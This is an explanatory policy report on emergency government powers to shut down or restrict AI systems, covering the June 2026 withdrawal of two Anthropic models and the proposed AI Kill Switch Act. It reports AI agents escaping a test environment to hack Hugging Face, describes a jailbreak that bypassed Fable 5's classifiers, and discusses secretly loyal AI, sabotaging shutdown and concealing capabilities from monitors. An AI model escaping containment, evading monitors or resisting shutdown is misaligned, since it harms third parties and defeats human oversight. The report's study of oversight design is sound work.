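# Safeguards set in advance for emergency interventions against AI risk: designs and whether they hold

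## What is an emergency AI intervention, and why limit it in advance?

An emergency AI intervention is a government order, issued under urgent or exceptional powers, to restrict, suspend, shut down or take over the development or use of an AI system. In the United States the idea became a practical matter in 2026. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company then suspended them for every user, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. In November a panel of experts advising California's governor recommended giving state officials a similar power to use when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom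 touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

People who support emergency powers over AI often want limits on them too. In this report, a safeguard is a rule that lawmakers set before an emergency to limit who may intervene, on what grounds, by what means, for how long and subject to whose review. The difficulty is that the government bound by the rule will also be the one that believes, or says, the danger is grave.

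The definition excludes a company pausing its own model and a regulator fining a developer in the ordinary course of business. Several proposals would require developers to keep a shutdown capability, meaning the technical means to stop, slow or restrict a system on demand. An order to use that capability is an emergency intervention, but the requirement to keep it is not.

### The main kinds

The most familiar emergency intervention is withdrawing a model from users. The developer runs the model on servers it controls or rents, so it can cut off access and later restore it. Milder steps are also possible. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would give regulators a graduated set of measures: throttling a model's capabilities, limiting access, suspending operations, and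 shutting it down completely.

A government can also halt a training run, the long computation that produces a model. The halt comes before the model is released to the public. Developers normally save their progress regularly, so a short halt causes delay and expense but loses little completed work.

Closing a data centre is blunter because it stops everything running in the building, including the work of customers unconnected to the danger. It may be the only option, though, if the developer will not cooperate or has lost control. The California plan would have developers prepare containment procedures with cloud providers, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The plan acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to stop. Withdrawing a model works only while someone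 the order can reach still controls every copy.

Restricting chips, the specialised processors used to train and run models, takes effect more slowly, because an order against sales or shipments limits what a developer can build next but leaves installed machines running.

Finally, a government can take over a developer by directing its staff or seizing its models and computers. Lawmakers tend to discuss takeovers with the other interventions, but unlike them, a takeover preserves the dangerous capability and transfers it to the government, which matters a great deal for safeguards.

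### Why governments want to act fast

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, ran on two models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They were taking a test of hacking skill with some of their usual safeguards disabled. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they got out of the test environment and onto the public internet from 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material useful for the test, and they compromised parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, began containment on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. It had missed an earlier chance to act on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network. The staff on call traced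 that activity to a test of the same kind and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Lieu's bill came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and one can see why a legislator would want somebody outside the company to hold a stop power. But the incident supports a duty to report warning signs at least as well as it supports a power to shut systems down, because no official could usefully have ordered OpenAI to stop during the attack itself. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the break-in until 20 July.

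### Two errors

A design for emergency powers can fail in two ways. The government can act too late against a real danger because it first had to assemble evidence, persuade a judge or wait for a vote. In the Hugging Face case, the compromise began three days after the agents first accessed the internet. The government can also misuse the power to punish a developer it dislikes, favour a competitor, keep a restriction in force long after the danger has gone, or gain control of the technology for itself.

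Many safeguards reduce one kind of error but increase another. An official who must show a judge compelling evidence before acting will issue fewer bad orders, but will issue some good ones late. A lower standard of proof would have allowed somebody to halt OpenAI's tests on 27 June, but it would presumably also halt many harmless tests that set off the same kind of alarm.

Some safeguards, though, such as an expiry date, a court hearing after the order takes effect and a duty to publish the reasons, add almost no delay at the start. Their weakness is that they apply later, when the government already holds the power and somebody has to make it give the power up.

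### The coup argument

How bad the second error could be depends on what the government gains by intervening. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who wants to seize a state has long needed the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do much of their work, and then their refusal would no longer matter.

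The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace human soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone with access to a system's development could build in a secret loyalty, which would persist as other institutions came to rely on the system. Or a small group could gain exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design. The people in a position to try include heads of state, military officials and AI company executives.

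An emergency gives a government a lawful way to gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI systems. It could take over the leading developer, or halt every developer except the one that works for it. Even if nobody planned a coup and the officials sincerely wanted to contain a dangerous system, they would then control that system, without rivals, at a time when the public has accepted unusual measures. A takeover therefore needs tighter limits than a shutdown, and a general shutdown that exempts the government's own use should count as a takeover, whatever its official name. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, among other things, rules against AI systems assisting in coups, audits to find secret loyalties, and access for several parties to the most powerful capabilities, so that each can check the others.

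The argument concerns systems that could replace people on a large scale in armies and ministries, and nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind. A reader who thinks such systems are decades away will give it little weight in designing a power for next year. Spreading access would also mean that more people could misuse a dangerous capability. Still, the argument identifies a danger that ordinary worries about overreach miss. Courts, voters and disobedient officials can put things right after most abuses of emergency power, but an abuse that made their cooperation unnecessary might be permanent.

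### The commitment problem

A government's promise to use emergency power narrowly and then hand it back is hard to believe, because the government will later have both the means and a motive to break it. This difficulty is called the commitment problem. The political theorist Jon Elster has written about it for decades through the story of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

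In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster describes self-binding, or precommitment, as a case where a person wants at time 1 to do A at time 2, predicts that he will do B instead unless something prevents it, and so arranges at time 1 for something to prevent it. One reason he might expect to change is passion, which for Elster includes fear and anger as well as drunkenness and craving. Passion can distort a person's view of the consequences, or leave him aware of them but too weak to resist, and in both cases a large enough penalty may still deter him. It can also blot out every other consideration, and then penalties do nothing and the act has to be made physically impossible. In one of Elster's examples, patients at a Denver clinic deposited letters confessing their cocaine use, which the clinic would send out if they relapsed. In another, a woman who used drugs gave her rent and food money to a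 friend before a party and told the friend not to return it before Monday, however much she begged. Legal penalties on officials resemble the letters. Multi-party authorisation, a technical arrangement in which an action needs the consent of several independent key holders, is closer to leaving the money with a friend.

A perfectly calm government has a commitment problem too. Elster shows this with a game between Adam, who moves first, and Eve, and he applies it to firms and trade unions. A legislature and a government fit the same shape. The legislature grants an emergency power or withholds it. The government then acts with restraint or without it. Write the government's payoffs as

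- *a* if it has the power and shows restraint,
- *b* if it has the power and shows none,
- *c* if it lacks the power and holds back,
- *d* if it lacks the power and improvises with whatever other laws it can find,

and suppose that *b* > *a* > *d* > *c*. The government would like to promise restraint, since *a* is better for it than *d*. But once it has the power it prefers *b*, the legislature can see this coming, and so the legislature withholds the power and the government improvises. Both do worse than they would have done under a promise that held. A government in this position has its own reasons to want a safeguard it cannot escape.

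The government will decline to bind itself if it would lose more than *a* − *d* by doing so, even where the legislature's gain would more than cover the difference. The legislature can't easily offer compensation, because a government paid in advance could take the payment and stay unbound. Reputation may reduce these problems, since a government that expects to ask for emergency powers again has some reason to behave. That reason is weakest in the situation the coup argument describes, where the government might never need to ask again.

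### Elster's second thoughts

Elster himself came to doubt this case for writing limits into law, and ideally into a constitution. In his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*, he had treated independent central banks and periodic elections as ways in which a democracy binds itself. By the time he wrote the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000), he had largely accepted a criticism from his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, that political actors try to restrain other people and never themselves. Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than his old view, and pointed out that Ulysses also constrained others when he put wax in his rowers' ears.

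His example from France is close to the present subject. In 1789 Louis XVI gathered troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was sitting. The constitution of 1791 then forbade the executive to bring regiments within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless the legislature asked for them. The king had no part in making this rule, which the assembly imposed on him after it had won.

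According to Elster, a deeper problem is that a society has no outside institution to hold it to its commitments, apart from international bodies with powers of enforcement. An individual can use a bank that will not release his savings for a year. Constitutions make change difficult but seldom impossible, and somebody can always act outside them. A ruler with complete power is the least able to bind himself. In the 1980s China's leaders may well have wanted to promise farmers that private gains were safe, but they had no way to stop themselves from interfering later, and the farmers often spent their profits instead of reinvesting them.

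Elster still thinks separation of powers can partly bind a government, as when a constitution gives monetary policy to a central bank that the cabinet cannot instruct. This makes Seip's remark less discouraging for AI powers. A legislature that limits a future executive is binding someone else, and the limit may hold because the executive does not control the body that enforces it. The limit is less secure when the government's own majority can repeal it. Elster also observes that constitution-makers can be expected to guard against sudden passions but not against their own permanent passions and interests. Panic about a rogue system is a sudden passion, whereas the wish to control a valuable technology is lasting, and lawmakers who share that wish have little reason to write strong rules against it.

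Tight binding may not be desirable. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asked why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people alive today. The practical worry is rigidity. One delegate to the Philadelphia convention of 1787 hated paper money but refused to ban it, because he could not foresee every emergency and thought a ban would have made the last war impossible to fight. AI changes so quickly that a rule that fits today's models may fit badly in a few years, and a government facing a real danger under such a rule would be tempted to ignore it.

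### Seven design choices

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that current proposals leave it unclear who activates the switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. The first three entries below cover those questions. The other four cover what happens to an order once an official wants to issue it or has issued it.

1. Trigger: what event or finding must exist before anyone may use the power? California's plan would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A draft bill from Anthropic uses numbers instead, a risk of $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or injured, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reported. Details of wording can matter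 more than the headline test. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents inside structured testing, which is where the Hugging Face breach began, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noticed.

2. Scope: which systems can an order reach, and which measures can it impose? California's plan would confine officials to the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. A power that covers takeovers needs separate treatment here.

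3. Decision-maker: who can issue the order, and does anyone else have to agree? Under Anthropic's draft only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a release, and a federal judge would decide.

4. Duration: when does the order end? A sunset clause ends it on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. California's plan would instead have the state rescind an order once the imminent danger has passed, so somebody has to make that judgement and admit it.

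5. Legislative vote: what happens if the legislature does nothing? Under an approval rule the measure lapses unless legislators vote for it. Under a disapproval rule it continues unless they vote against it, so that silence favours the government.

6. Court review: does a judge examine the order before it takes effect or afterwards, and does it stay in force in the meantime? Anthropic's draft puts the judge first. In California the order would apply at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

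7. Disclosure: what must the government publish about the order and its evidence, and how soon? California's plan would require an investigation after every shutdown. The terms of such an inquiry deserve attention. When OpenAI asked two outside research groups to study the Hugging Face incident, it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported, and the alert of 27 June fell outside those dates.

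## What happened when the US government had two AI models withdrawn in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest systems without a licence. Within five hours, both were unavailable worldwide. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, following private talks with the company. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, called it the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial model already in wide public use. The officials acted under very few of the seven kinds of limit set out above.

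### From launch to withdrawal

In April Anthropic had given an earlier model, Mythos, to a small group of companies. Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic wanted firms that run critical systems to patch their software before hackers had similar tools. This programme, Project Glasswing, began with 12 partners and grew quickly. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the administration approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecommunications firm soon after the government asked. But trust had suffered, and the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls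 before the next launch.

That launch came on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was released to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking attempts. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards beforehand, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

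Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Accounts differ on how the White House heard of it. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call about something else, and that officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Nolan notes that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials on the evening of 11 June or the next morning.

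The two sides' accounts of 12 June also differ, mainly over how much warning Anthropic had and how much it knew. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not specify. An official said the administration had by then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and that he refused. According to the AI Daily Brief, a newsletter summarising the press coverage, Amodei asked for more time and information. All of these accounts are consistent with officials asking for the model to come down and Anthropic leaving it up.

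According to the timings Axios's source gave, the 90-minute deadline passed at about 2:30 p.m. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours later, so the deadline was for an earlier, informal demand and not for the legal order. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, instead treats the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

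### What had Amazon found?

Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said on the night of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. In a fuller account on 30 June, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that Fable had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It added that every other model it tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. According to The AI Daily Brief, The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's researchers had not obtained functional exploit code at all. The code may have demonstrated the flaw without being a usable attack, but the published accounts don't make this clear.

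Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, thought the response was far out of proportion. According to CEPA, a policy institute, she found that the researchers had taken open-source code with known flaws, planted some new ones and asked Fable to review it for security problems. When Fable refused, they asked it to fix the code instead, which is the kind of request defenders make every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

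Two other reasons for the order circulated, and neither depended on how impressive Amazon's demonstration was. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though Nolan notes that nobody could say what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic says officials never raised it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an administration official told Axios the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own systems. That is a coherent reason for a short delay, and it would apply to any model as capable as Mythos, jailbroken or not.

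The public evidence about this jailbreak favours Anthropic, but much of it comes from Anthropic or from an expert whom Anthropic approached, and the government published no technical evidence to check it against. The government's request for a fix was not absurd, since Anthropic built a classifier within three weeks that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. However, nobody has suggested that Anthropic could have built it in 90 minutes. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

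### How a rule about foreigners took the models from everyone

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses through the Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It normally issues new controls as public rules, but it can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to get a licence for certain transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

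Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in countries such as China and Russia. The 2018 act, at section 4817(b)(1) of the US Code, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Lutnick used these provisions to require a licence before Anthropic could supply either model to any country, or to any foreign person wherever located. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reasons, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

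The order led to a full shutdown mainly because the phrase "wherever located" extended it to foreigners inside the United States. Export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule exempts citizens and permanent residents but covers, for example, a Canadian on a work visa in Chicago, and it covered many of Anthropic's own engineers. To comply while keeping its American customers, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of every user, and it had no reliable way to find out. R Street, a think tank critical of the order, points out that people sign up with an email address and can disguise their location with cheap software. Because a mistake could bring criminal penalties, the company switched the models off for everybody.

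Transformer argues that officials knew this would happen and used a rule about foreigners to get a general ban. The earlier demand supports that reading, since both sides say officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, with no mention of keeping it available to Americans.

### Was the order lawful?

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, thought there was at least a plausible legal framework. He wrote *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, so he had to work out what the government might be trying to control and considered three possibilities.

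Export law best fits the model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect hardly anyone except the company's foreign staff. The law might also cover some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein doubted that it covers access to the running model. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American online software, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend them to such use. He concluded that the government could justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which the two sides disputed.

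Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which drew on the text of the letter, found the letter's claim of legal authority strained. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in listed countries, yet he applied it to all foreigners. A deemed export also requires the "release" of technology, but Fable's users send questions and receive answers without seeing the weights or source code. The bureau had explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

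The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If access lets someone copy the technology, then access might amount to releasing it. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answer a release. Rozenshtein's theory about dangerous answers avoids the problem, because a user does receive the answers. But Lutnick named the models themselves in his letter, and he did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone to build.

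The two readings are closer than "plausible" and "strained" suggest. Under both, it is doubtful that remote use of a model is an export, and the letter's wording made the government's more promising argument harder to use. Older official guidance supports that doubt. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control, and the bureau still had them on its website. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, presents the government's case more favorably: export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a frontier model is just the kind of dual-use capability they exist for. That is a good argument for controlling models, but it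 doesn't show that a model is exported when it answers a foreigner's question.

Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology. One of them, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the following month. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority. The department withdrew the order a week later.

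### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Many observers suspected the jailbreak was a pretext. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February, after the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using the models in their Pentagon work. No American company had received that label before. Anthropic was still fighting it in court when Lutnick's letter arrived.

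Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. But months earlier he had accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded to the export order by writing that every day proved him right to have thrown the company out. The government also did not impose the same control on other public models that, according to Anthropic, could find the same flaws.

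An official told Axios that no other model on the market had passed the bar set by Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the government first. OpenAI's next release partly supports this explanation. On 26 June, at officials' request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The National Security Agency's lobbying before the launch also suggests that some of the concern was sincere. Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties after launching and declining to withdraw. It is hard to know how much of that difference came from the timing and how much from dislike of Anthropic. Nolan reports that Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether this was lawfare against one company or extreme hawkishness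 about national security. Both could have motivated the same group of officials. Because Lutnick could act without stating any facts, outsiders had no finding to check for signs of a pretext.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists say no developer knows how to build. The talks progressed after Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials. Amodei took a hands-off role, which Fortune (2026) says helped reduce friction.

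Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that adequate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use it, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign staff. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable, which was built for the public, but the government could approve its users by name, which it could not do with Fable's.

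On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day with the new classifier, which Anthropic admits also blocks more harmless coding requests. Mythos 5 stayed with a set of US organisations. The licence requirement had gone, but officials still had a say in who else could have the model, because Anthropic went on coordinating with the government about access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to the government "picking the customers", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

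Lutnick said that in return Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models. He kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic said it would give the government early access to its most capable new models and a share of its computing power for government testing and research, though it described some of this as continuing existing work.

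Press accounts differ on how long the ban lasted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, says two weeks, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, says about three. The order lasted 18 days, and Fable's users waited one day longer for access.

### The order against the checklist

| Design choice | What the June order contained | Limit on the government |
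|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk of military-intelligence use, with no facts stated | Weak |
| Scope | Two named models, but every foreign person in every country | Weak |
| Decision-maker | The Commerce Secretary, with no consent from outside the executive branch | None |
| Duration | "Until further notice", with no criteria for lifting it | None |
| Legislative vote | No vote to approve the order or to end it | None |
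| Court review | No judge beforehand; a lawsuit possible while the order stayed in force | Weak |
| Disclosure | No published reasons; the public learned the wording through Bloomberg | None |

The order did well on speed, which the checklist doesn't measure. Both models were gone about a day after Jassy called Bessent. If the jailbreak had really given anyone with an account Mythos-level hacking ability, that speed would have been very valuable.

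It did not require such a wide scope, though. Lutnick's letter of 26 June shows that he could exempt named partners and Anthropic's foreign employees. The same exemptions on 12 June would have kept Mythos 5 available to the companies using it for defence. They would also have spared Anthropic's foreign researchers, who, Rozenshtein warned, might be needed to repair the flaw. They would not have helped Fable's ordinary users.

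The department and the company ended the order by striking a bargain, which both had reasons to want. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation of $965 billion. The government risked damaging confidence in the American AI industry, and European politicians were already citing the episode as a reason to stop depending on American AI. A small developer with few foreign customers could have exerted much less pressure and might have waited longer.

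The missing limits also affected what Anthropic had to promise. On 2 June the president had signed an executive order on AI that expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that four weeks later Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He had also obtained promises about models that did not yet exist. If the export control order had included an expiry date or published criteria for release, Anthropic could have waited or met the criteria. Because the order was open-ended, the company had to find out what the department would accept. Anthropic could face the same situation again, because Lutnick's withdrawal letter, as Spencer Fane observes, contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

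## What limits would the proposed US laws place on a shutdown order?

H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is the main attempt in Congress to replace June's improvised order with a power designed for the purpose. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to maintain a shutdown capability and allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order them to use it. The bill sets AI-specific conditions for issuing an order and provides a dedicated route to court, but it has almost no provisions on how an order ends.

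### Who the bill covers

The bill applies only to companies that pass two financial tests. The company must operate an AI system that was developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. It must also offer that technology to outsiders through an interface or hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that supply a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

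The revenue test leaves a gap for new developers. If a developer's first model proved dangerous a month after launch, the bill would not cover it, because the developer would have no revenue from the year before. Anthropic would presumably have qualified in June through its older Claude models, though a strict reader could object that Fable 5 itself earned nothing in 2025. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a larger gap. According to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu accepts that the bill as written would not affect them.

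The thresholds could also change, because the Secretary, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology within 90 days and every year after that. This would keep the law current, but it would also let the official who holds the shutdown power decide who is subject to it. Roll Call reported that the agency would also decide which incidents count, but the rulemaking clause in H.R. 9917 mentions only companies and technology, so the definition of an incident would probably stay as Congress wrote it.

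### Four kinds of incident

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
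- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second has a threshold of seriousness. The bill gives examples of loss of control, such as a system altering its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights, but the list is open-ended. AI agents pursue unintended goals fairly often. *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (Lieu, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. If the model behind it came from a covered company, a Secretary could plausibly call that a loss of control and issue an order. Shutting down the whole model would be absurd, but the bill's only safeguard against that is its proportionality rule.

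In another respect, the trigger is tighter than the bill's supporters suggest, because the emergency power requires that an incident "has occurred". Lieu describes a power over models that pose a catastrophic risk, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has praised the bill for letting the government act on a "credible risk". That phrase comes from the clause about which technical capabilities developers should maintain. An official who foresaw a disaster would have to wait for a listed incident, although a minor act of concealment might well come first and provide grounds for an order.

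### What the Secretary could order

The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It may require the company to stop the model answering requests, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, or shut the system down. Lieu describes this as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do", but the emergency clause contains no such sequence. The bill instead requires the department to consider a graduated set of milder steps, from throttling a model to moving its users to an earlier version, when it writes the technical rules for developers. A court could still test whether an order was proportionate, but that standard is looser than California's proposed "least restrictive measure".

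The developer would carry out the order itself. The bill gives the department no direct access to developers' servers, as Anadolu Agency points out, so it doesn't seem to let the department take over a developer. But the listed measures are only examples of what an order may include, and no clause forbids an order that closes a model to the public while the government keeps its own access. Under the coup argument, that kind of order needs the tightest limits.

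The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement. All three work for the president.

### After the order

The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, confirm that it has complied, and notify users where practicable. The duty to notify users is useful because it would make it hard to keep an order affecting a popular model secret.

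The company then has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition counts as refused. This at least stops the department from stalling, so the company will know the outcome within a week. The company also has 60 days from the order to seek review in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. The bill sets no timetable for the court, and it neither grants nor denies the court the power to suspend the order during the case.

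Orders have no expiry date, and the Secretary has no duty to revisit them. The Secretary must send Congress a report on the incident, the measures ordered and the company involved. The bill sets no deadline for that report, though it gives companies 15 days to report incidents to the department. Congress doesn't vote at any stage. The bill gives users no appeal, so Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June order, would have had to look outside the bill for a way to challenge a shutdown.

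These gaps are worse in combination. An order could be justified when issued but unnecessary by day 90. By then, the company could no longer petition the Secretary, which it had to do within two days, or go to the D.C. Circuit, which it had to do within 60. It might try an ordinary lawsuit over the refusal to lift the order, but under the bill itself it could only ask the department what the department wanted, much as Anthropic had to.

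Outsiders would also struggle to judge whether an order was justified. H.R. 9917 exempts non-public information that companies submit from federal, state and local disclosure laws. The exemption serves a fair purpose, since companies will report more candidly if competitors and hackers can't read the reports. But the department would base its finding largely on that information, and the bill doesn't require it to publish the finding.

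Penalties run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order, after notice and the chance of a hearing. The fines are civil, although Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties in June. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could afford to refuse an order for some days while it argued that the order was unlawful. This gives some protection against abusive orders, but it would protect a reckless developer just as well. The department could also ask the Attorney General to seek relief from a district court.

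### Would the June jailbreak have counted?

According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), the bill addresses the June episode, the Hugging Face break-in, and future cases where a deployed model "goes rogue or has insufficient guardrails". Insufficient guardrails are not among the four kinds of incident.

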